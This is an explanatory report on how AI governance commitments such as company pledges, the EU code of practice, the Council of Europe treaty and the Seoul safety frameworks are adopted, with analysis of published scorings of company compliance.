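# Adoption of AI governance commitments, from company pledges to treaties

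## Kinds of AI commitment and what adoption means

AI governance commitments are public promises by companies and states about how they will develop, test, release or oversee artificial intelligence. A promise counts if it names a practice to follow, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Governments and AI developers have made many such promises since 2023. Counting signatories, the usual way to report on these commitments, can mislead. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's public register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The treaty needs five ratifications,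 at least three from Council of Europe members, so it is not yet in force for anyone, including the EU.

### Who promises what to whom

The loosest instrument is the company pledge, in which a group of companies, typically gathered by a government, publicly promises to do certain things. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, explain that a company can decline to sign, or sign and then do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in a way that nobody can verify, all without penalty. Often nobody is assigned to monitor compliance. A breach does some damage to the company's reputation, provided that somebody notices. A recent pledge, the White House accord of September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety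 Accord*. By early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration and the six signatories had set deadlines for parts of it, including the end of the month for hiring an external auditor. Deadlines make it easier to judge whether companies keep a pledge, but they don't add a penalty for breaking it.

When a company makes an agreement with a government, it owes its promise to a particular office, which will notice if the company doesn't keep it. The main American examples involve CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, which is housed in NIST, the federal standards institute, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding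 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions no sanction for a developer that stops cooperating. The terms of such agreements can also change. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the priorities of a new administration.

Companies can choose whether to sign a code of practice tied to a law, but the legal duties behind it are binding either way. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the code creates no obligations beyond the Act's. A company that signs promises to meet the Act's requirements by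 following the code, and in return the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company does so. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and the Commission warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. If a signatory breaks the code, any enforcement therefore happens under the Act, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the Act's duties on these providers with fines.

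The commitments states make to one another at summits are usually worded so generally that it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI*, it "encouraged" transparency from the companies developing the most advanced models, which is more a hope about what those companies will do than a commitment by the signatories. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

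A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they owe its duties to each other. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature contains no penalties for breaking it. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and, within two years of joining, report on what it has done. A Conference of the Parties can then make recommendations. Parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choosing, and any of them can leave on three to four months' notice. A binding commitment can also be less precise than a voluntary one. The treaty calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" and leaves each state a good deal of room to decide what is adequate, while the White House accord, which has no legal force, sets a deadline for hiring an auditor.

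### Signing, carrying out and checking

Adoption has three steps: an actor signs a commitment, carries it out, and has someone else check that it did. For a treaty, the first step includes both signature and ratification, and a state that signs without ratifying has not taken on the treaty's duties.

Actors do not always take the steps in order. A developer that refuses to sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act, so it may be doing much of what the signatories do. Counting signatures would then understate how far the practice has spread. More often, counting signatures overstates it, and outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has carried out its promise when nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, 15 of them that year and Apple in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no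 indicators and looked only at what each company had itself disclosed. A zero meant that they had found no sufficient public document, so a company with excellent security and no public account of it would score the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments never obliged companies to publish anything. The ones are also imperfect evidence because they rest on the companies' own descriptions. The scores measure disclosed conduct, which lies somewhere between carrying out a promise and having an outsider confirm it.

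Checks on a commitment can also take place out of public view, so it matters who does the checking and who learns the result. In August 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Under such an arrangement, officials may know whether a developer kept its commitment, but everyone else has to take the officials' word for it.

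Uptake is the share of a commitment's intended actors that have reached a given step. It depends on both the step and the denominator, the group from which the share is taken. For example, suppose that 50 companies develop AI models and that 10 of them are frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in existence. Twenty companies, including 9 frontier developers, sign a pledge to let outside testers examine every new model before release. Eight signatories, including 6 frontier developers, let testers in. An independent body confirms that the tests took place as promised at 3 companies, all of them frontier developers.

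| Step reached | Of all 50 developers | Of the 10 frontier developers | Of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Carried out | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| Checked by someone else | 6% | 30% | 15% |

A sponsor of this pledge could correctly report uptake of 90%, and a critic could just as correctly report 6%. The share of signatories carrying out the pledge can also rise without any change in practice. If 10 of the 12 companies that signed and did nothing were to withdraw, that share would rise from 40% to 80%, although no company had tested any more models. This measure is suitable for judging whether signatories keep their word, but not for judging how widely developers follow the practice. For a practice aimed at the most dangerous models, the group to count is usually the frontier developers.

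In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Google and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta had declined to sign. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models, though others may sign it. The total of 21 counts Fastweb and Google equally and doesn't show how many companies the chapter was written for.

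### Compute, thresholds, testing and safety frameworks

Many of these commitments turn on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A modern AI model is in essence a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running the model on examples and nudging the parameters, over and over, so that its predictions improve. All of this is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard approximation is

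compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the job in about five weeks. A developer can do this sum before training starts, from the plan for the run, and check it afterwards from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

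That makes compute convenient for lawmakers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies, and the EU uses two. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or expecting to reach it. According to PPC Land, the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated. American rules have used 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure and can't be tested until the model exists. The threshold also determines the denominator, since lowering it brings more developers under the duty.

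In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outsider evaluates a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or for weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests. The two kinds of test require different access. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, so, as NIST explains, developers frequently give the American testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. To test the safeguards, evaluators leave them on and try to get past them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten states, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed at Bletchley Park that it was important to collaborate on such tests before and after release. NIST describes its agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to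 decide how to respond to a bad result.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to work along these lines. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, to explain how their mitigations would keep them from crossing those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A framework might treat the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software as dangerous, and require that a model with this ability go only to vetted customers. The developer then depends on testing to learn whether a new model has the ability, and a weak test can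 miss it, so that the framework's safeguards are never applied.

### Compliance cost and departure from existing practice

The compliance cost of a commitment is what an actor gives up by keeping it. This includes staff and money, but also delay, disclosed secrets and ground lost to rivals, and these are hard to convert into one another. An American executive order of June 2026 dealt with early government access to advanced models. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that companies consider allowing for up to 30 days of such access in their release schedules. For a developer racing a competitor to market, a month's delay could plausibly outweigh the wages of the people running the tests.

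Departure from existing practice is the part of a commitment that the signatory was not already doing when it signed. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe treaty involved only a small departure, at least on paper. In the declaration that the Dutch government reproduces, the EU undertakes to apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, which is dated June 2024, about three months before the EU signed the treaty. Much of the Act had yet to take effect, so the commitment required more change in practice than in law.

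A commitment's cost and its departure from existing practice can vary separately. A developer that already runs a large testing programme can sign a testing pledge without any departure. Keeping the pledge is expensive, but signing it adds little beyond the loss of freedom to stop testing. For a rival with no such programme, the whole expense of the same pledge would be new.

Departure is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing what a company did before it signed and what it would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments include accountability measures, such as requiring each company to report six months after signing on what it has done under each promise, partly to clarify whether it changed its conduct at all. Without such reports, the best evidence is often timing. If a company publicly described a testing programme a year before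 signing, the commitment cannot be the reason it started the programme, though signing may still have kept the programme going.

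## The White House commitments of 2023

The White House commitments are eight promises about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Sixteen companies made them to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. No law backed the promises and, unlike the accord of September 2026, they required no outside auditor. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Outsiders therefore know about compliance mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

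### Three rounds of signatures

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity. Those four companies signed the commitments on 21 July, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a young AI developer. Eight more signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This second group was more varied, as Cohere and Stability AI mainly train models, while Nvidia mostly sells chips and Palantir sells data-analysis software. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), Apple joined in July 2024. By then it had launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices.

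The administration presented the promises as a temporary measure before government action. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody specified who would decide when that had happened. President Biden built on the commitments in an executive order in October 2023.

### What the companies promised

Two of the promises concern safety. First, employees and independent experts would red-team every major public release of a new model, meaning they would deliberately try to make it do something harmful. They would test whether the model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or break into computers, what it could do with tools and physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased. Second, the companies would set up or join a forum to share information with each other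 and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Two more commitments concern security. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, for instance by paying bounties.

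The remaining four are meant to earn public trust. The companies would mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or data about their origin, and offer tools for checking whether their systems had made a given item. They would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and effects on society. They would research societal risks such as discrimination. They would also help build AI that addresses problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

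Some of these promises are far easier to check than others. Whether a company has a bounty programme that covers its AI systems is a yes-or-no question, but the promise to protect children is open to interpretation. Wang and colleagues point out that it could mean preventing models from generating abuse material or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

### Which models the promises covered

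The commitments that mention particular models cover only some models, and the White House changed which ones between rounds. In July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited them to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, giving as examples of that frontier GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The limit excluded every model already on the market, although the administration announced that the companies were making the commitments immediately.

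In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model rather than the industry's. The two rules differ for every company except the one with the industry's best model. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on some measure of overall capability and the industry's best scores 90. If the company then releases a model that scores 75, the September rule covers it and the July rule doesn't. Under the July rule, a company well behind the frontier could have signed and never released a model the promises covered. Neither rule covers a new model that is cheaper but less powerful than the company's best.

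The September signatories also had more room for interpretation. They promised to red-team in ways consistent with privacy laws and their contracts, and to examine the listed dangers only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use. They also acknowledged, in a new passage, that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. For a company behind the frontier, the September version therefore covered more models but committed it to less definite testing of each. The White House did not specify which version applied to Apple.

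### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The promise to "empower trust and safety teams" has no test for whether a company has kept it. Wang and colleagues therefore based their 30 indicators on phrases in the commitments, with two to seven indicators for each promise. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company received a one on an indicator only if its own public documents provided evidence for it, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

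They collected documents published up to 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly by using a language model to search for what each company had done under each indicator. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at that date. They did not first check that the flagship was powerful enough for the promise to cover it, so a July signatory whose best model trailed the industry could lose points for not doing something it had never promised for that model.

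Two of the four authors scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then settled the other 117 through discussion. The initial agreement is only moderately better than chance, because about half of the final scores were ones, and two people assigning ones and zeros at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published.

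### The results

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or 4 points, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50.0%, according to the results section of the paper's September 2025 revision.

The abstract of that revision instead gives a mean of 52%, as does the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. The figures for model weight security differ more, at 17% in both abstracts and 22.9% in the results. This second difference comes from Palantir's score. In the full grid of scores, Palantir gets all three points for weight security by default, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models. The 16 companies have 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) with those three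 included, and 8 (17%) without them. The lower figure is the better guide to what companies disclosed, since nobody found any evidence about how Palantir protects weights.

The averages for whole promises don't show the large differences between their parts. The table uses the grid in the September 2025 revision, including the default points.

| Promise | Average score | Part that the most companies satisfied | Part that the fewest companies satisfied |
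|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | Marking images, detection tools, work on standards (15 of 16 each) | Marking audio (14) |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations, results of adversarial testing (5 each) |
| Research societal risks | 55% | AI safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Share information | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
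| Red-team models | 35% | External red-teaming (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Address society's challenges | 35% | Supporting research and development (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | Including AI in an existing bounty programme (7) | Setting up bounties, contests or prizes (4) |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Secure storage (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

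All 16 companies describe what their models can do, which they have strong commercial reasons to do anyway. Compliance with the promise to share information was lower for its more demanding parts. All 16 satisfied the part about joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 agreements to let the institute test their models. This pattern is consistent with companies doing the easiest parts of a pledge first. But private exchanges are also the hardest for outsiders to see, and a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government, so some of the difference could come from how compliance was measured.

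### Points for promises that did not apply

The highest average in the table, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, had no flagship models or systems that produce audio or images and received full marks by default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and put the average for the other eight at about 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that develops a technical standard for labelling content. The other two are Stability AI, which missed one point, and Apple, which received no points because it had announced that it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

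Default points also affect individual companies' scores. Palantir got 7 of its 14 points from promises that did not apply to it. Apple, which had models that could generate images, was not eligible for any default points. Without the 32 default points for marking content and Palantir's 3 for weight security, the companies together have 221 of a possible 445 points, slightly under half.

A better design would exclude inapplicable indicators from a company's total. Wang and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by tailoring the commitments themselves to individual companies or to particular roles in the supply chain.

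### Disclosure as a measure of compliance

Because the scores are based on disclosure, a company can score zero despite doing a good deal of relevant work. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM and Nvidia sell security services, including some related to detecting insider threats, but scored zero for protecting their own models' weights. They did not clearly disclose that they use these measures themselves, though at least one of them probably does. Companies also have a good reason to withhold details, since describing how they protect their weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company satisfied each indicator for weight security, so others could probably publish more without harm.

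The scores can also be too generous. Cohere got its point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge, which is much less rigorous than having experts test every major release. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal.

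These problems are smaller for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish, so a missing report suggests a broken promise. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study that many signatories fell short. But the companies had promised to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible, and some of the flagship models may have fallen outside the scope. The scorers were also strict. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia published some safety tests but got no point because the tests did not cover dangers such as chemical and biological weapons.

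Companies' own claims about compliance are not much of a substitute. Eight of the 16 companies had discussed, in published materials or elsewhere, how their conduct related to the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with their claims. Meta, for example, counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the scorers wanted evidence that it shared more than what was public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to specific actions, which at least lets readers see what the company believes it has done.

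Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review contacted the seven July signatories directly a year after they signed, and all but Inflection answered. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting. These findings broadly agree with the later scores, which is some reassurance that the scores are not just a product of the method, although both rest on what companies were willing to say. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached the conclusion in its title, but several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action.

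### Whether signing changed what companies did

Two groups of companies scored much higher than the rest. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September.

These two findings are nearly the same one, because the Forum's six members are the seven July signatories without Inflection, which scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. In effect, the study compares six large or leading developers with ten other companies, so it can't separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being such a developer. Inflection's low score is a hint that signing early does little by itself, but one company is too little evidence to be sure.

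The scoring explains part of the gap between Forum members and non-members. Members received two of their points largely because they belong to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Leaving out those two indicators narrows the gap from 33.7 points to about 30. Most of the default points went to companies outside the Forum, so removing only those points widens the gap to about 40. Members therefore do disclose more than non-members, whatever the cause.

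Wang and colleagues suggested that the July signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. They thought it unlikely that having longer to publish explained the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months. Their explanation is plausible, because the administration had been talking to four of the July signatories since May, and a promise to test for self-replication makes more sense for OpenAI than for Adobe. But other explanations fit the scores equally well. Large developers may have more staff to write documentation, or face more pressure from journalists and researchers to publish it.

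The scores cannot show whether signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues' search tool looked for company actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a programme that began in March 2023 could earn the same point as one set up to keep a commitment. They also scored only signatories, so the scores cannot be compared with those of similar companies that never signed.

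Commentators at the time disagreed about how much was new. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) listed "significant new security testing" among the companies' commitments. According to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety*, observers noted that many AI companies already followed many of the practices. Both could be right, because a company that had tested earlier models might still have to test the next one more thoroughly.

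The Frontier Model Forum may be a new step that the commitments prompted. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month in which they promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices. They may have founded it to keep that promise, but the timing is also consistent with their having already planned it and promised something they were about to do.

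The evidence behind these scores also ends in December 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5. Both companies have since released far more capable models. The promises about dangerous capabilities and stolen weights matter most for these later models, and a company's record with o1 or Claude 3.5 is weak evidence of how it has treated the newer ones.

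## The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The commitments address what a company will do if it finds dangerous capabilities in a new model. Companies that signed the earlier White House commitments had promised to test for such capabilities, but not to respond in any particular way if they found them.

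### What the companies promised

AGORA's archived copy of the full Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a list of practices that closely matches the eight White House promises, from red-teaming to marking AI-generated content. Nine of the 16 companies had already signed those promises, so the list added almost nothing for them.

The companies also made a new commitment to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company took adequate measures against it. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. If no measures could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

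Publishing a safety framework is much easier for a company than stopping the development or deployment of a model. Publishing takes some staff time, and critics will quote the document back at the company. A company that stops may lose the money it spent on training the model, and may lose customers to a rival that continued. The promise to stop makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue.

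Other passages give companies leeway. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so, like the White House commitments of July 2023, they in effect exempt companies well behind the leaders. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. Nobody is assigned to judge whether companies keep their commitments, and each company need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its conduct.

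### Who published a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The commitment to publish therefore required little further work from these three companies.

Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, tracks all 20 signatories in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares a version of the list from shortly after those four joined with the December 2025 version.

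| Signatories | Joined | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | May 2024 | Published | Published |
| xAI | May 2024 | Published a draft | Published |
| Magic | February 2025 | Published | Published |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Not published | Published |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related document only | Related document only |
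| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | Not published | Not published |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | February 2025 | Not published | Not published |

Around the deadline, ten of the original 16 signatories (63%) had published a safety framework, if xAI's draft counts, though one or two may have been a few days late. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

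Nvidia followed soon afterwards, and then the number of published frameworks stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in its March edition, and METR's list still had twelve in December, or 60% of the 20 signatories. There is little sign that the rest have caught up since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

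Nine of the 11 American signatories have published safety frameworks, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one. Part of this gap may exist because companies without frontier models have less to write about. That can't explain all of it, because Cohere and G42 published frameworks and Mistral did not.

The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments had some effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by the following March there were twelve. Several companies that had no framework before Seoul had one by about the date they had promised, which is better evidence of changed behavior than any available for the White House commitments. The companies may also have been preparing for legal requirements, since the EU, California, New York and Illinois have since made rules about such frameworks.

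### What the frameworks contain

OpenAI's framework, for example, describes how each kind of danger it tracks could lead to severe harm and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

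The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares all twelve frameworks. All of them describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, and only seven address how testers should draw out everything a model can do. Tests that don't do this may miss a dangerous ability. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about half cover AI that automates AI research.

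Fewer of the companies set conditions for halting their work. Nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had both, while Cohere had neither. At the end of 2025, 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with conditions for halting both development and deployment, as the Seoul text requires in the extreme case. METR recorded whether such conditions existed, but some are much firmer than others.

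Counting frameworks also hides how much some of them differ. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but most fall far short of the catastrophes described in the other frameworks. xAI's framework includes numerical thresholds, but only as ones that the company "may utilize".

### How outsiders graded them

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed grading. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. The criteria come from a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper gives supporting quotations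 and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best-practice score was 75%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

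All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which means stating the greatest risk they would accept in terms of probability and severity. For example, a company could say it would accept "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that our model helps cause 1,000 deaths". It could then use that limit to set rules for particular models, such as how well its filters must perform once a model reaches a given score on a virology test. Without a stated tolerance, the company's choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders can't easily tell when it starts accepting more. Most of the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

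The frameworks were also weak on who makes decisions. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic got 75% for describing such a role in detail.

The average score of 18% measures companies against the standards of industries with decades of practice. The companies didn't promise in Seoul to meet those standards, so one could keep every Seoul commitment and still score badly. The scores also reflect only what companies have published, as do Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments. The most important finding here, which doesn't depend on the scoring scale, is Stelling and colleagues' conclusion that the language is too vague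 for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it has kept its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave letter grades in July 2026. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts graded each company's framework after reading the evidence, weighting the four indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while Mistral failed. Z.ai received a D- despite having no framework, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Both gradings put Anthropic first, but they are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

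### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) plainly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic says the policy changed what it built. To meet the policy's requirements for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It activated this set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025 and later judged the burden reasonable.

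Anthropic rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second category, and Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to hold back a model.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it dropped the promise before ever having to pause under it.

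The company also gave practical reasons. Some safeguards it had expected to need for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The thresholds were hard to apply too. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models already exist.

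This last problem may have made the old promise counterproductive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis of the rewrite, the researchers Williams and Freund relate the argument that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause. The promise would then distort the company's judgement of whether a threshold had been crossed, which the promise depends on.

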